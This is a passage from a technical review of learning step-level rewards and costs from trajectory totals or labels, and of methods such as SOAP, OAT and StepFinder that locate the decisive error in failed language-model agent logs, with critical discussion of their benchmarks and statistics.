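The training objective does not guarantee this accuracy. A network with enough memory could count the time steps spent in the treasure zone, predict a reward of 0 until the last step, and predict the whole sum there, and its totals would still be perfect. The same thing happened with mathematical reasoning, where maximum pooling put the whole prediction on the last prefix. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers, which may have made such solutions harder to learn. They could choose that size because they had designed the tasks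 and knew that two numbers were enough.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards. Each agent also received the model's memory, because its other inputs did not show whether it had the key. Agents trained with the third design came closest to those given the true rewards and the true hidden state, and outperformed them in the timed-treasure and spacecraft tasks. Agents given the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly. Early and colleagues suspect that some errors in the learned rewards made the spacecraft task easier to learn, so an agent's success does not prove that the rewards were accurate.

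The models also tolerated a good deal of label noise. When the researchers swapped labels between trajectories, the third design remained more accurate than the memoryless network with clean labels until at least 30% of the labels were wrong, except for step rewards in the timed task. But a computer program had generated all the labels, and people rarely give exact numerical totals. Early and colleagues note that people find it easier to compare two trajectories or to call one good or bad.

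Later systems also turned a total into values for single steps. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides the reward for a language model's answer among its tokens, in proportion to the reward model's attention to each. *EBaReT* (2025), a system for automated bidding, divides the total reward for a bag of steps according to scores from another network. Any division would add up to the same total, so the totals alone are not enough to tell whether either method credits the right steps. Early later worked on conjunctive pooling, which Jia and colleagues then tested on chains of reasoning.

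### Learning to act from totals

Theoretical work came to focus on whether an agent can learn good behaviour from totals. This is difficult because better behaviour may produce trajectories that are not in the log. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the log consists of random choices. Any particular sequence of choices then has a probability of about one in a million, although each action at a given step appears in about half of the trajectories.

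Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it is enough for the single choices to be common. They fit step rewards to the totals by least squares and use them to predict the average total of a new policy, meaning a new rule for choosing actions. For totals between 0 and 1, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, the error is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

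where $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of trajectories. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the log does. In the 20-step example it is at most 2. The guarantee covers the new policy's average total, so errors on single steps can remain if they cancel.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that an agent learning a policy from the total rewards of trajectories of length $H$ needs on the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total. This assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. They prove that no method can improve on the growth with $H$ and $\varepsilon$ by more than logarithmic factors. When $\varepsilon$ is a fixed share of the maximum total, doubling the length quadruples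 the number of trajectories needed. Recording a reward for every step would reduce that number by a factor of about $H$.

The same paper shows that yes-or-no labels can be much worse. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, as under the standard assumption, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. In the 20-step example, suppose that one of the two actions is right at each step. A random attempt has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting all 20 right, so a log of a few thousand attempts will almost certainly contain only failures. Always predicting failure would be accurate but would not help the agent choose actions. If the label were the number of right choices, 20 trajectories with linearly independent choices would be enough to find the right action at every step.

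Other kinds of yes-or-no label are easier to learn from. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) assume that the labels "good" and "bad" come from a model with unknown parameters. They give an efficient algorithm whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the agent makes more attempts.

### Learning costs from unsafe trajectories

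People can often recognise that a trajectory was unsafe without being able to measure how unsafe it was. Burnwal and colleagues give the examples of vehicle accidents and toxic replies reported by chatbot users. SafeMIL starts with a small set of unsafe trajectories and a larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe ones. It has to learn safe behaviour from these recordings alone, without acting in the environment.

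SafeMIL's bags contain trajectories, not steps. A negative bag holds $K$ trajectories from the unsafe set, and an unlabelled bag holds $K$ from the mixed set. The instance sought is a safe trajectory, so an unlabelled bag counts as positive if it contains at least one. If a share $\alpha$ of the mixed set is safe, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K$$

It is 0.89 with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $K = 10$, and practically 1 with the 128 trajectories per bag that Burnwal and colleagues used in their main experiments.

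A network $\hat c$ gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. The score of a bag $B$ is the average total cost of its trajectories, with slightly less weight on later steps:

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t)$$

Training compares a negative bag $B_n$ with an unlabelled bag $B_u$ and penalizes the network unless the negative bag scores higher:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + \exp\big(\text{Score}(B_u) - \text{Score}(B_n)\big)\right)$$

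The loss is 0.13 if the negative bag scores 3 and the unlabelled one scores 1, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed. SafeMIL then trains an agent to imitate the unlabelled trajectories, giving much more weight to those with a low estimated cost.

Under Burnwal and colleagues' theorem, the negative bag has the higher score with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$, provided that unsafe trajectories have similar costs. If the unsafe trajectories' costs are exactly equal and safe trajectories cost less, a single safe trajectory is enough to lower the average cost of an unlabelled bag.

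The formula fails when the costs vary. Suppose half of the unsafe trajectories have a cost of 100 and half have a cost of 300, while safe ones have a cost of 10. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $K = 10$, the negative bag has the higher true cost only about 76% of the time, not the 89% given by the formula, because an unlabelled bag may contain more of the trajectories with a cost of 300. Larger bags still help because their averages vary less, and the proportion rises to over 99% at $K = 128$. But if the marked trajectories have lower costs than the unsafe ones in the mixed set, larger bags make the wrong order more likely. For example, if the marked trajectories have a cost of 100 and the unmarked unsafe ones 300, the average cost of the mixed set is 242, which is higher than that of the marked set.

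Even when the bags are in the right order, the loss does not determine the level of the costs. If all trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to every step's cost raises both scores by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged. Step costs of 0.3 and 0.7 therefore fit as well as 0.05 and 0.45, or 0.55 and 0.95, but a cut-off of 0.5 would flag one step in the first case, neither in the second and both in the third. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between infinitely long trajectories also leave such a constant undetermined, even with unlimited data, whereas an exact total would determine it.

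SafeMIL restricts costs to between 0 and 1, but the learned costs can still be wrong. With very large bags and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the cost is near 1 for every step more common in the unsafe set than in the mixed set, and near 0 for every step less common. The learned costs therefore show which steps are typical of unsafe trajectories, not how dangerous each step is. In one benchmark task, which uses a four-legged robot called Ant, the unsafe trajectories earned an average reward of 2,865 and the safe ones 1,865, so a harmless step typical of fast progress could receive a high cost.

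### What the SafeMIL experiments measured

The benchmark has six simulated tasks. In three, different robots have to move quickly without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three an agent has to avoid hazards while navigating. Burnwal and colleagues kept only trajectories that earned more than half of the maximum reward. They labelled the quarter with the highest penalties unsafe and the quarter with the lowest penalties safe, and left out the rest, so the data contained no borderline cases. Each task had 50 trajectories marked unsafe and 200 unlabelled ones.

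The table compares SafeMIL with the safest of four rival methods on each task. Costs are relative to a reference agent that had access to the true rewards and costs, so a negative number means the method was safer than the reference agent.

| Task | SafeMIL | Safest rival | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.86 | 25.68 | 29.88-fold |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.16 | 60.43 | 5.97-fold |
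| Walker2d, speed limit | 1.19 | 6.91 | 5.54-fold |
| Point-Goal1, navigation | 5.61 | 10.33 | 1.86-fold |
| Point-Button1, navigation | −10.26 | −15.41 | 0.51-fold |
| Point-Circle2, navigation | 39.18 | 4.83 | 0.12-fold |

SafeMIL was clearly safer in the speed-limit tasks, and its agents kept at least 87% of the reference agent's reward there. The paper's headline figure, a 3.7-fold improvement in safety, is the median of the last column, midway between the two middle values of 1.86 and 5.54. In two of the six tasks, a rival method was safer.

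These ratios also depend on where zero is. If the reference agent in the Ant task had a cost of 10, the full costs would be 35.68 and 10.86, and the improvement would be 3.3-fold instead of 29.88-fold. For Point-Button1, a ratio has no clear meaning because both numbers are negative.

The evidence that bags are necessary is mixed. The competing method that did best on Point-Circle2 learns from pairs of single trajectories. When Burnwal and colleagues varied the bag size, larger bags made the Swimmer agent safer up to a point, but on Point-Goal1 bags of one or eight trajectories did slightly better.

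In *OSIL* (2026), the same three researchers compared single trajectories instead of bags. They also called it unrealistic to assume that unlabelled trajectories are all either low-cost or high-cost, although they had built the SafeMIL benchmark that way. OSIL's unlabelled set included high-reward trajectories of any cost, and its agents were still safer overall than those trained with the rival methods.

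A more direct test of OSIL compared the predicted total cost of each trajectory with the true total. The predictions recovered the true totals in three of the six tasks and partly in the other three. This is evidence for the predicted totals but not for the predicted costs of single steps, since different step costs can add up to the same total. OSIL's training also makes the internal representations of neighbouring steps more similar. This generally made the agents safer, but it could make a dangerous step harder to distinguish from the harmless ones around it.

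## Failed trajectories of language-model agents

When a language-model agent fails, the engineer often has only a log marked "failed", without a numerical total or labelled steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed SOAP to find the decisive error using a collection of such logs. They tested it partly on Who&When, a set of 184 failed trajectories that Ge and colleagues also used for FAMAS.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed trajectories from teams of agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the trajectories, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from a hand-built system, Magentic-One, and average 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the decisive errors, or nearly half an hour per trajectory. The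 best of the first automatic methods found the step with the decisive error only 14.2% of the time.

In one of the longer trajectories, the agents had to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Connecticut to Colombia by FedEx, DHL or USPS. At step 8, the browsing agent had instructions to look up DHL's rates, but it clicked on a FedEx calculator and returned an empty form. The coordinating agent then noted that it had the FedEx information. The agents spent another 65 steps looping, making new plans and repeating clicks, and the attempt ended without any prices.

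The experts marked step 8 as decisive, but some later steps look worse. The last one repeats an earlier web search and returns 13,000 characters of page data. A method that scores each step separately can easily blame such a recovery attempt instead of the click at step 8. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this problem downstream contamination.

### Scoring steps by how unusual they are

SOAP passes each step, together with the task and the steps before it, through a language model that needs no extra training. It averages the model's internal activations over the words of the step, which gives a vector of about 4,000 numbers. It then pools the vectors from all the failed trajectories and treats them as a mixture:

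$$P = (1-\phi)\,P_{\text{ordinary}} + \phi\,P_{\text{failure-related}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the unknown share of failure-related steps, which include the decisive error and any later steps it affects. As in the standard assumption, each failed trajectory contains at least one failure-related step, and the earliest such step is the decisive error. But SOAP analyses the pooled vectors without using the boundaries between trajectories.

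The analysis uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the vectors are largest overall and ranks them. SOAP keeps the first 20 directions and selects a consecutive group of them, the band $C$. A step $s_t$ with vector $v_t$ gets the score

$$S(s_t) = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \langle v_t, u_c\rangle^2 \text{ over all } c \text{ in } C}$$

where $\langle v_t, u_c\rangle$ is the projection of the step's vector onto direction $u_c$. Suppose the band has two directions. A step with projections of 3 and 4 has an average square of 12.5 and a score of 0.08. A step with projections of 1 and 2 has an average square of 2.5 and a score of 0.4. The second step is more suspicious because it has less in common with the bulk of the recorded steps.

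### Passing suspicion back

SOAP corrects for downstream contamination with the help of the model's attention, which indicates how much a later step draws on each earlier one. For each step $t$, SOAP keeps the earlier steps that receive the most attention and rescales their shares to add up to 1. The share of step $i$ is the weight $w_{i,t}$. The new score of step $i$ is

$$\tilde S(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma D_i$$

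Here $D_i$ is the weighted average score of the later steps that draw on step $i$, where $w_{i,t}$ is the weight of step $t$. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of this average to add.

In one short trajectory, an agent submits code that crashes because a search returned nothing, and the next step is the error message. The code has a score of 17.4 and the error message 21.6 (both in thousandths), so the message looks worse. For this data set, SOAP keeps only the strongest link from each step, and the message's strongest link is to the code. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the code's score rises to $17.4 + 0.6 \times 21.6 = 30.4$. No later step has its strongest link to the message, so the message stays at 21.6 and SOAP correctly identifies the code as the faulty step.

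SOAP also finds the wrong click in the DVD trajectory, but for a less convincing reason. The correction raises the click's score from 2.59 to 2.74, which puts it above the final search, whose score stays at 2.65. A gain of 0.15 is typical in this trajectory for steps that later steps draw on, and the search gains nothing because no steps follow it. Here the correction mainly puts the last step at a disadvantage, which helps only if that step is a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

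On the shorter Who&When trajectories, passing suspicion back from later steps to earlier ones raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. Giving all later steps equal weight raised it only to 40.2%, so the attention weights mattered there. On the longer trajectories, where early errors should contaminate later steps most, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 34.5%, which is one more correct trajectory in one of three test runs.

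### What failures alone leave open

The mixture equation does not determine which component contains the faults. Suppose 90% of the recorded steps belong to a cluster $A$ and 10% to a cluster $B$. The faulty steps could be those in $B$, but they could equally be those in $A$. They could also be spread over both clusters, because

$$0.9A + 0.1B = 0.8A + 0.2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B\right)$$

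Requiring at least one faulty step in each failed trajectory is not enough to identify which steps are faulty, because the hypothesis that every step is faulty fits any collection of failures. The same is true with a finite list of step types.

SOAP closes this gap by assuming that failure-related steps are rare, so the main directions describe ordinary behaviour. It also assumes that these steps look different in the model's representations, with smaller projections onto the chosen band. The DVD trajectory casts doubt on the first assumption, because 66 of its 73 steps (90%) are failure-related if every step from the wrong click onwards counts.

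*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) makes the opposite of the second assumption. It looks for false statements in an unlabelled mixture of true and false answers from a language model. It also decomposes the model's representations, but treats a large projection as a sign of falsehood. One difference is that it first subtracts the average vector, so its main directions describe departures from the average. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the mixture alone doesn't imply either.

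SOAP takes its 20 directions from the failed trajectories, but in practice it relies on some labelled steps to choose which directions to use. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a fifth of the trajectories, with their decisive errors marked, to choose one of 210 possible bands of directions, the layer of the language model and the settings for passing suspicion back. For the shorter Who&When trajectories, the chosen band finds 39.2% of the decisive errors before suspicion is passed back. Using all 20 directions finds 12.2%, about the same as guessing.

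Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also replaced the directions with random ones and chose the other settings again. Accuracy was still 33.3% on the shorter trajectories and 25.3% on the longer ones, compared with 47.6% and 34.5% for the full method. Much of SOAP's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on what it learns from failures.

Another experiment took the directions from 50 trajectories of a different benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use software tools. On the shorter Who&When trajectories, accuracy was 42.9% when those 50 were failures and 38.1% when they were successes. On the longer ones, it was 28.7% in both cases. This is modest evidence that failures are more informative than successes for this method.

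### How accurate SOAP is

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues randomly split each of five collections of failed trajectories, using 30% to find the directions, 20% to choose the settings and 50% for testing. They averaged the results over three such splits. The table gives the percentage of trajectories in which each method named exactly the right step. SOAP used the language model Qwen3.5-9B.

| Collection | Average steps | Random choice | SOAP | Best rival with the same model | Best rival with GPT-4o or GPT-5 |
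|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 8.7 | 12.1 | 47.6 | 39.7 | 49.2 |
| Who&When, hand-built | 51.6 | 5.1 | 34.5 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| CORRECT-Error | 10.1 | – | 61.8 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 20.5 | 8.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 27.1 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 29.3 | 5.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 28.3 |

All the competing methods in the last two columns use a language model to find the mistake. On every collection, SOAP beats those that use the same small model. It takes less than a second per Who&When trajectory, while ErrorProbe, the best of these methods on both Who&When sets, takes about six seconds.

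The test sets are small. The hand-built part of Who&When leaves only 29 trajectories for testing, so each one changes the measured accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Ten correct answers out of 29 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 20% to 53%. The three splits reuse the same 58 trajectories, so averaging over them reduces this uncertainty less than three separate samples would.

Part of SOAP's lead may also come from the labelled steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the labels they had used to choose SOAP's settings. On the shorter Who&When trajectories, where the labels came from about 25 attempts, the classifier found 43.9% of the decisive errors, compared with 39.7% for the best rival using the same model. On the longer trajectories, with only about a dozen labelled attempts, it found 20.7%, well below SOAP.

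Stronger language models have reduced the need for special methods, at least on short trajectories. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models the whole log and asked for the decisive step. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, identified that step in 46.8% of the shorter Who&When trajectories and 27.6% of the longer ones. The comparison with SOAP is approximate because this test used the complete sets instead of half of each. Much stronger models have appeared since.

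### Learning from successful trajectories

Another approach is to learn what successful attempts look like and flag whatever departs from them. The method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, OAT, needs about 100 successful trajectories and no failures. It also represents steps by a language model's activations. A small neural network then models how these vectors change over an attempt, using an equation for continuous change that takes the observed steps as input. If $h_t$ is the vector for step $t$ and $\hat h_t$ is the network's reconstruction of it, the step's anomaly score is

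$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2$$

Training makes this error small on successful trajectories, so a large error means that a step doesn't fit the usual pattern. OAT can flag either the three steps with the highest scores or every step that scores above a cut-off, which is set so that 20% of the steps in a separate group of successful trajectories exceed it. The cut-off therefore falsely flags about one clean step in five, which would be about ten steps in a 50-step trajectory that resembles the successful ones.

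OAT's developers tested it on 88 failed MCP-Atlas trajectories, in which they had marked every step that contributed to the failure. With the cut-off, OAT's average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faulty steps found, was 0.435. GPT-5 scored 0.181, and choosing one step at random scored 0.255. But Isolation Forest, an older anomaly-detection method, scored 0.411 even though it evaluates each step separately, so modelling the sequence added little. OAT ranked a faulty step above a clean one in the same trajectory only 63% of the time.

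On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive error in 45.1% of trajectories. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran OAT on the test sets they had used for SOAP, it identified the exact step in only 16.7% of the shorter trajectories and 10.1% of the longer ones. Comparing OAT with SOAP doesn't cleanly compare successes with failures as training material, because OAT had learned from a different benchmark, while SOAP had access to other trajectories from the test benchmark and used step labels to choose its settings.

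Learning from successes also brings back the coverage problem. OAT could flag the harmless reading of the migration guide in the earlier example, because no successful trajectory contains it. A mistake that agents often make and repair would look normal, because many successful trajectories contain it. OAT's developers acknowledge that an anomaly is not necessarily a cause of the failure.

They also report that OAT's earliest flag fell before the decisive error in 68% of Who&When trajectories and after it in 32%. They conclude that the method finds the onset of a failure more often than its symptoms. But an early flag can be a false alarm, and a method that flags many steps will usually flag an early one.

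*Error Trace Regression* also measures how far each step departs from healthy trajectories. It then uses this departure and the step's position to estimate how likely the attempt is to be heading for failure. On three benchmarks of household tasks, general questions and online shopping, it found the root cause with a sensitivity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for scoring steps by their probability under a language model. Sensitivity is the share of root causes found and ignores false alarms, so flagging every step would score 1. The paper proves that its estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the true value as data accumulate. The proof concerns the statistical model and doesn't establish that the most abnormal step caused the failure.

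### Learning from synthetic mistakes

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, use another method to avoid labelling by hand. They give a language model a failed trajectory and prompt it to write a new one for the same task, with different reasoning and a different mistake. The model also labels the step containing the mistake in each new trajectory. This method produced 1,564 training trajectories for the algorithm-generated part of Who&When and 2,604 for the hand-built part.

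StepFinder turns the content of each step and the name of its agent into vectors. One network reads the sequence in both directions, and an attention layer then relates each step to all the others. The final score has three parts:

$$\text{score}_t = \ell_t + \beta\,\Delta_t - \gamma\,\frac{t-1}{T-1}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the network's own score, $\Delta_t$ measures how abruptly the trajectory changes around step $t$, and the last term lowers the scores of later steps. In a trajectory of $T = 11$ steps with $\gamma = 0.4$, it subtracts 0.2 from the score of step 6 and 0.4 from the score of step 11. This term is a cruder remedy for downstream contamination than SOAP's, because it favours early steps whether or not the later ones depend on them. Without it, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 27.0% on the shorter trajectories and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the longer ones.

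Those accuracies depend on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues tuned StepFinder separately for the two parts of Who&When, using learning rates that differ by a factor of 100. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested StepFinder with a different model for turning steps into vectors, it found only 15.9% and 13.3% of the decisive errors.

Synthetic mistakes can also be easier to recognise than real ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks whose creators had inserted errors into trajectories. In one group of 311 trajectories, the last step with any written reasoning from the agent was the inserted error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these error labels also found the error at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

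A second benchmark mixed inserted errors with natural ones. A classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read all the steps so far, found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the classifier's gap, since all the coding failures had inserted errors and most failures of tool-using agents were natural. Zhu and colleagues generate whole trajectories instead of inserting single errors, so StepFinder's training data need not have the same flaws but could contain similar clues.

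### Several mistakes and one decisive error

Most failed trajectories contain more than one mistake. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 of them and found 381, or 7.6 per trajectory. Fifty of these errors were decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect. In mathematics, Jia and colleagues could look for the first error because they set aside chains of reasoning in which the model corrected itself. Agents, however, often go on to fix their first error.

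The standard assumption ignores the order of steps, so a method needs other information to single out the decisive error. SOAP uses attention, and StepFinder uses position.

The decisive error is also hard to define precisely. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and acting correctly in all later steps, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Read literally, this definition selects the first mistake in any solvable task, because correcting it and everything after it leaves no mistakes. Even a typing error that the agent fixed at once would count as decisive if it came first. The annotators instead tried to choose the most damaging mistake, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

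*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three annotators mark any steps they thought had led to a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one annotator. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a trajectory may contain poor steps besides the one marked decisive. Exact-match scoring gives a method no credit for naming one of these, though an engineer might find the answer useful. OAT's developers avoid this problem on MCP-Atlas by marking a set of contributing steps, without requiring that correcting any single one would have saved the attempt.

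The standard assumption would not count the wrong click in the DVD trajectory as faulty, because the agents had 65 more steps to go back and find the FedEx price. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how often failures in customer-service tasks contain a step that makes success impossible. They replayed each failed attempt and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. The share was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks.

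In most of the other failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a person while success was still possible. The agent failed because of an action it didn't take, so no recorded step is faulty in the strict sense. Naagarajan and Streif label the point at which the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. A rule that names the last step without reading the trajectory is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, the same rule does little better than chance.

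They recommend subtracting the accuracy of always naming the best fixed position from a method's score. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared SOAP with choosing a random step and choosing the longest step, but not with choosing a fixed position. That comparison would be most useful for the shorter Who&When trajectories, which have at most ten positions.
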